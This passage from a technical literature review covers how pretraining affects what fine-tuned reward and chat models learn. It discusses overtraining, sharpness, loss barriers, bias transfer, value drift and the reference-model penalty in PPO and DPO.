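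Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was worse. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on a reasoning benchmark. The team did not see this decline in the 7-billion-parameter version, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

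To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models for different lengths of time and then added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and beyond a certain point the extra damage outweighed the gains from longer pretraining. A lower learning rate could limit the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

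Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on data from Anthropic-HH, a well-known collection of human preferences, but they were training a chat model, not a reward model. They measured lost abilities, which matter less for a reward model because it no longer has to write text. A fragile base model might also lose its inherited preferences more easily, but it could just as well lose features that the reward model needs, and its preferences would not necessarily move toward those of the judges.

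### The base model's training recipe

Later work suggests that the length of pretraining is only part of the explanation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for how much fine-tuning raises the original pretraining loss:

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} H\, \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights and $H$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss. If two base models move equally far but the loss curves twice as steeply around one of them, that one forgets roughly twice as much. Researchers call a base model in a steeply curved region sharp and one in a gently curved region flat.

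Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured sharpness in public checkpoints of several language models and found that it rose as the pretraining learning rate fell. The clearest example was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Fine-tuning changed the model's features by about the same amount from any checkpoint before that final phase, but by much more once the phase began. Forgetting rose suddenly at the same point. This timing suggests that the falling learning rate, and not just the number of training tokens, makes models fragile, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

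Watts and colleagues changed the pretraining method to obtain flatter base models. With standard pretraining, fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on computer code raised its original loss by 0.5. When they pretrained it with an optimiser that avoids sharp regions, the loss rose by only 0.1 for the same performance on code. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also helped, even when they made the base model slightly worse.

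Weight decay in pretraining also affects how well a model learns new tasks in fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay coefficients and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The usual coefficient is 0.1, but models pretrained with 0.3 to 1.0 generally learned the new tasks better. For a 1-billion-parameter model with long pretraining, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

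Two base models that look equally good can respond quite differently to the same fine-tuning, which makes matched runs with reward models harder to interpret. Low plasticity in Qwen is another possible reason why Christian and colleagues found no narrowing in the Qwen reward model, but none of these studies measured values or compared Qwen with Llama or Gemma.

### Small steps keep more of the base model

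Developers who fine-tune a model that another company pretrained can still choose the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter language models on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates and compared the runs at equal training loss. The models trained at high learning rates had lost more of the base model's general abilities.

At any given training loss, features had also moved further in models fine-tuned at a high learning rate. The team measured this movement as the average angle between the main directions in the hidden representation before and after fine-tuning, which is zero if nothing has changed.

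The first 100 steps suggest why. When the team made a single step longer, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each further increase in length lowered the loss by less. Suppose that one long step turns the features by 10 units and lowers the loss by 0.10, while a step half as long turns them by 5 units and lowers it by 0.07. At those rates, short steps need only about 7 units of turning to lower the loss by 0.10, so they reach the same loss with less change to the features. Rofin and colleagues saw the same pattern in diagonal linear networks, the simple models covered earlier.

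This finding has a good chance of carrying over to reward models. Training a reward model changes the same kind of features, and the models in the experiment were only a little smaller than those Christian and colleagues trained. If it does, two reward models with the same preference loss could differ in how much of their base model they retain. A higher learning rate might then weaken an inherited preference, but it could also damage useful features. The Bradley–Terry loss and LoRA could change the size of the effect, so the effect would need to be tested in reward models.

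### Loss barriers

Performance alone can't show whether two runs have found the same solution. If the networks have the same architecture, researchers can average their weights and check whether the result still works. They do this at every mixing proportion $a$ between 0 and 1 and record the largest rise in loss, called the loss barrier:

$$B = \max_{0<a<1} \Big[ L\big(a\theta_1 + (1-a)\theta_2\big) - a L(\theta_1) - (1-a) L(\theta_2) \Big]$$

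If two networks have losses of 0.30 and 0.34 and the average of their weights has a loss of 0.90, the barrier is at least 0.58. The networks lie in separate low-loss regions with worse solutions between them. If no mixture of their weights does noticeably worse than the two networks, researchers usually treat them as being in the same region.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that image networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed in one low-loss region despite differences between the fine-tuning runs. The pretrained weights in effect determined which region that was.

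Language models don't always behave this way. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2023) found large barriers between some text classifiers fine-tuned on the same task. The classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words, while another relied on simple rules of syntax. Noise in fine-tuning is enough to produce these differences, which are an example of underspecification.

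Kwok and colleagues isolated this sensitivity by removing all other randomness. They copied a network at a chosen step, altered the copy's weights slightly, and trained both versions on the same batches in the same order, so any difference at the end had to come from the alteration. In a small image network with random starting weights, changing a single weight at the outset was enough to produce a barrier. The same change caused much less divergence when they made it just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes had any effect.

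Pretrained networks tolerated far larger disturbances. In image networks, fine-tuning was also more stable after longer pretraining, but this was not always true of language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps, and on two of five tasks the last checkpoint had the largest barriers. OLMo, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, could also become less stable with longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues suspect that these models had fitted their pretraining data too closely and become brittle, much as Springer and colleagues describe.

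The distance between two networks' weights predicted the barrier between them well in image networks but poorly in language models. The distance LoRA has moved a reward model's weights would therefore be a poor measure of how much its solution has changed.

Barriers can't show whether Llama and Gemma reward models converge, because weights of different shapes can't be averaged. Even networks of the same shape may order equivalent neurons differently if they were pretrained separately, so researchers must first try to match the neurons. Barriers are more useful for comparing reward models built on the same base model. For example, researchers could average the Llama reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. A large barrier would suggest that the additional pairs led to a different kind of solution.

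### Stable fine-tuning can hide a strong dependence on the start

If every fine-tuning run from one base model ends in the same region, the shared starting point may be the only reason. Runs from another base model may converge just as closely on a different solution, so convergence from a single base model doesn't show that training has overcome path dependence.

Suppose that researchers train reward models from many base models, with several fine-tuning seeds for each, and score them all on one value. Let $v_b$ be the variance due to the base model and $v_s$ the variance due to the seed. The base model then accounts for a share

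$$\frac{v_b}{v_b + v_s}$$

of the total variance. If both variances are 4, the share is 50%. If fine-tuning becomes more stable and $v_s$ falls to 1, the share rises to 80%, although the base models differ exactly as much as before. More consistent fine-tuning has only made their influence easier to see.

Stability doesn't prove that the starting point matters, either, because a convex problem with a single best solution leads every run to the same place, whatever the seed or starting weights. Only comparing runs from different pretrained models can show whether the starting point matters. Eisenstein and colleagues made that comparison with T5 and found that reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often than those with different ones. For reward models, this is more direct evidence than any measurement of loss barriers.

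The fine-tuning seed can still matter a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks, changing only the random seeds. The starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data contributed about equally to the variation in results. Both should affect reward models too.

This noise can be almost invisible on ordinary test data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on familiar kinds of examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

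A reward model's ranking of "love" and "freedom" could vary between seeds in the same way, because one-word answers are also unlike most preference data.

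## Inherited biases and values in fine-tuned classifiers and chat models

To find out how later training affects a bias, researchers have to measure it in the pretrained model and again after the later training. They did this first with classifiers and more recently with chat models. Their results seem to conflict on whether pretraining or later training matters more, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

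### Planted biases in image classifiers

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a bias so that they would know what to look for. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained a classifier on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned the classifier on other image collections that did not contain the square, and measured how often adding the square to a test image turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

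The square still caused errors after fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues explain that, for a linear classifier, gradient steps move the weights only along directions that occur in the training data. The same reason applies to a reward model with fixed features. The bias survived most strongly when they froze the pretrained network and trained only a new last layer, and was weaker when they trained the whole network. Surprisingly, the number of pretraining images with a square made no clear difference to how much of the bias survived.

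The team also tried to correct the bias by adding squares to the fine-tuning images at random, so that a square no longer predicted anything. Some of the bias remained when they kept the network frozen, but it disappeared when they trained the whole network.

A bias involving gender was harder to remove. The team pretrained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones on a dataset with four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces split equally among the four groups. Even when fine-tuning could change every weight, the classifier still relied on gender more than a classifier pretrained on balanced data did. This may be because a pretrained network soon classifies the balanced faces correctly, after which the gradients are small and do little to change how it uses gender.

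A fine-tuned model can inherit a bias that nobody deliberately planted in the pretrained model. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, and found that pasting such a shape onto the test images skewed its predictions. The shape had no such effect on a classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

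### When the fine-tuning data contain the same bias

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) came close to the opposite conclusion for text classifiers in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they measured stereotypes in the model, such as whether it gave "he" a higher probability than "she" in a sentence about a surgeon. Afterwards, they measured how often the classifier recognised surgeons from biographies that used each pronoun.

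They then altered the pretrained model and repeated the fine-tuning. In some runs they added random noise to the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), and in others they used an algorithm to remove stereotypes from the embeddings. They also trained classifiers with no pretraining. The occupation classifier's biases hardly changed. Across 28 occupations, the biases with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64.

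The fine-tuning data explained much more of the result. When the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate on those biographies, relative to those using "he", was 6.5% higher. Reducing the stereotype measure by 0.3, about the reduction the algorithm achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Pretraining may still have contributed to the bias, since the biographies contained much the same stereotypes as the pretraining text and either source could have produced the bias alone. To separate the two sources, Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned identity terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data. The pretrained classifier kept its pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new patterns, while the correlation for a classifier without pretraining was only 0.09. Steed and colleagues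 suspect that RoBERTa had learned from web text that people often use these words as insults.

Deleting the comments left the fine-tuning data with no information about those words, so the pretrained model's associations determined the outcome. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation also had little effect on the pretrained model, even though the data then covered both groups equally. Equal numbers did not remove the differences in wording between the two groups' biographies.

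Changing the pretrained model to reduce bias may work better if the change affects more than the embeddings. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tunes a language model on one task with an added objective that reduces bias, then resets the classification layer and fine-tunes the model on a second task without that objective. The paper reports that the reduction in bias can carry over to the second task. This method trains the whole encoder, which may be why it worked when editing the embeddings did not.

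### Polite speech in eight training runs

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how chat models weigh honesty against kindness and tracked that balance through training. Of the studies of chat models, theirs is the closest to the reward model experiments.

They started from two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used two feedback datasets. UltraFeedback is a synthetic dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection of human preferences mentioned earlier, puts more weight on harmlessness. The team also used two training methods:

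- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with a reward model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the preference pairs directly and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the model at the start.

The combinations made eight runs. Each run began with one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, followed by one epoch of DPO or PPO. The team tested checkpoints from the second stage.

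In the test, someone has baked a cake, for example, and asks what another person thinks of it. The chat model learns the person's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". To infer values from these choices, Murthy and colleagues used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It gives the probability of reply $u$ when the real opinion is $s$ as

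$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\big]\Big)$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the real rating. The social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the average rating the listener would infer, since higher ratings are nicer to hear. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ is higher for replies that make the speaker appear to have a particular balance $\phi$ between kindness and informativeness, from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative). The three $\omega$ weights are the values that the team wanted to estimate, and $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best reply.

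For example, suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" assigns this a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the probability is 0.3 and the average is 2.3. If we leave out presentation and set $\alpha$ to 4, a speaker with weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness chooses "terrible" about 10 times as often as "not amazing". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker chooses "not amazing" about three times as often as "terrible", so we can infer the weights from observed choices.

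The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. With both datasets and both methods, Qwen put more weight on information and less on presentation than Llama did. UltraFeedback led both models to put more weight on information, and HH-RLHF led both to put more weight on kindness, but neither dataset made the two models converge.

The one exception was $\phi$ under PPO, which ended near 0.7 for both base models with both datasets. Under DPO, $\phi$ approached 1 for Qwen but stayed more balanced for Llama. A gap between base models can therefore close on one measure while remaining on others in the same runs.

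The early change followed by a lasting gap resembles what Christian and colleagues found in reward models, but one epoch is a short test. Murthy and colleagues also report only a peak learning rate, so the rate presumably fell later in each run, which would slow any late convergence. Their error bars reflect three wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs. On the other hand, supervised fine-tuning gave both base models the same example answers before the first measurement, which the team notes may have narrowed the gap between them.

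### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the instruction datasets of OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, and separately on Flan, which had been used for T5. Three seeds for each combination gave twelve models.

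They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from psychology. For anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether the amount should exceed 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

The team used each model's 32 scores to calculate how far apart any two models were. They then grouped the models by pretrained model, by instruction data or at random. The silhouette score in the table is close to 1 for tight, separate groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

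| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. In their comparison, the pretrained model clearly matters more than the instruction data, but the effect is modest. Models with different pretraining were only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and the corresponding difference for instruction data was 4%. Seed noise adds to every distance, which shrinks both percentages, so they probably understate the two influences.

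The biases were often almost absent before instruction tuning. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of valid arguments, the pretrained models scored 0.04 (OLMo) and −0.03 (T5). After their developers fine-tuned them, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo-based models still scored below zero and most T5-based ones above it. So each pretrained model seems to have had a tendency to develop the bias in a particular direction when fine-tuned. A base model's features could affect a reward model in a similar way.

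OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the study can't show that their pretraining text caused the effect. The team used LoRA for its own runs, which might have preserved more of the pretrained models, but it found the same grouping among public models that other developers had built by training all the weights of Llama 2 and Mistral.

### Large changes after pretraining

Other studies have tracked values through the stages of training and found that later training changes them greatly. Olmo 3 is well suited to this because its developers released the model at every stage. In one evaluation, each version of the 7-billion-parameter model answered about 44,000 questions, each of which set two of 265 values against each other. Another language model judged which value each answer favoured, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these judgements into a ranking.

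The ranking of values changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instruction following and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, which used only tasks with checkable answers. Instruction fine-tuning moved cautious values up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down. Much of this may come from a single behavior, since a model that refuses risky requests scores higher on many cautious values at once.

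*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) traced models' opinions on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of four purely pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on each of two instruction datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and Alpaca contains synthetic tasks. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. In a sample of 100, its classifications matched the researchers' 92% of the time.

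Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of the model's stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share was near its peak after 9% of the steps. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

Preference training on UltraFeedback had smaller effects. The table shows how many percentage points the supportive share changed under each of three training methods. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

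| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change | 20 | 1 | 27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, though the largest exceed the change in Llama's support for immigration after training on Alpaca. They explain that in standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected responses express nearly the same values, so the labels give little signal about which values to favour. This matters for reward models too, because they learn from the same kind of pairs. When the team used a synthetic dataset whose paired responses differed in values, preference training could change the model's opinions, and the outcome depended on the training method.

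### Change within a model and convergence between models

Large changes after pretraining are compatible with a lasting influence of pretraining. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the changes that later training makes to some measure in chat models built from base models A and B, then

$$\text{gap after} = \text{gap before} + (\Delta_B - \Delta_A)$$

Fine-tuning changes the gap between two models only if it changes them by different amounts. Suppose one model gives neutral answers on immigration 20% of the time before fine-tuning and another does so 50% of the time. If fine-tuning adds 40 points to both, the gap is still 30 points, even though both models have changed a lot. If fine-tuning takes both to 90%, they rise by 70 and 40 points and the gap closes. The second model rises by 40 points in both cases, so a researcher who follows only that model can't tell whether the gap closed.

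The Olmo 3 evaluation covers only one base model, so it can measure change but not convergence. Bhatia and colleagues could have measured both with their two model families, but they report only the changes and leave the role of pretraining to future work. Their immigration plots suggest some convergence, because training on WildChat made both the Llama and the Qwen model mostly neutral. They released their code and data, so other researchers could calculate the gap between the two models at each checkpoint.

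If that gap closed, the result would still be consistent with the lasting differences Itzhak and colleagues found. WildChat includes many opinionated discussions, so training on it directly teaches a model what stance to take. Instruction datasets probably contain few examples that would teach a model to resist anchoring, so the pretrained model has more influence on that bias.

Whether pretraining or fine-tuning data looks more influential also depends on the models and datasets chosen. OLMo and T5 are very different models, while Bhatia and colleagues chose two datasets for their contrasting content. An experiment with similar base models and very different datasets would make the data look decisive, and the reverse choice would favour pretraining, so neither result gives a general ranking of the two.

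### The pull of the starting model

Chat models have one reason to stay apart that ordinary reward models lack. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and DPO has the same comparison built into its loss. The formula given earlier for the ideal result of reinforcement learning implies that, for two answers to one prompt,

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \beta\,\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]$$

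If two chat models train with the same reward and $\beta$, the last term is the same for both, so training leaves the difference between their log-odds unchanged. More preference data can improve the reward, but it can't remove this difference.

Suppose one chat model answers "freedom" rather than "love" 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and another does so 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). If the reward term adds 1 to the log-odds of "love" for both models, these figures fall to about 60% and 8%. If it adds 5, they fall to 2.6% and 0.2%. The first model's odds of answering "freedom" remain 16 times the second's, but with a strong enough reward the difference almost disappears from the answers users read.

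The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models does not include the base model's preferences, so the data support the same solution for every base model. In DPO, the preference pairs determine how far a chat model should move from its starting preferences, so models with different starting preferences have different targets. A lasting difference between chat models is therefore weaker evidence of incomplete learning than a lasting difference between reward models.

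The strength of the penalty may help explain the one case of convergence in the polite-speech study. Murthy and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 for PPO, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1,000 in the formula above, while the equivalent $\beta$ for DPO was 10. PPO could therefore move the models much further from their initial preferences, and $\phi$ converged under PPO. But the other weights stayed apart under PPO too, and one epoch may be too short for either method to come near its ideal result. SimPO, which has no reference to the starting model, produced the largest shifts toward support in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, although it also differs from DPO in other ways.

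With PPO, a chat model can also inherit values through the reward model. Murthy and colleagues used the same reward model in all their PPO runs, so any bias it had from its own base model was the same in each. If a developer builds both the chat model and the reward model from Llama, the chat model might inherit one preference for agency from its own base model and a second through the reward model. This design would not detect the second.
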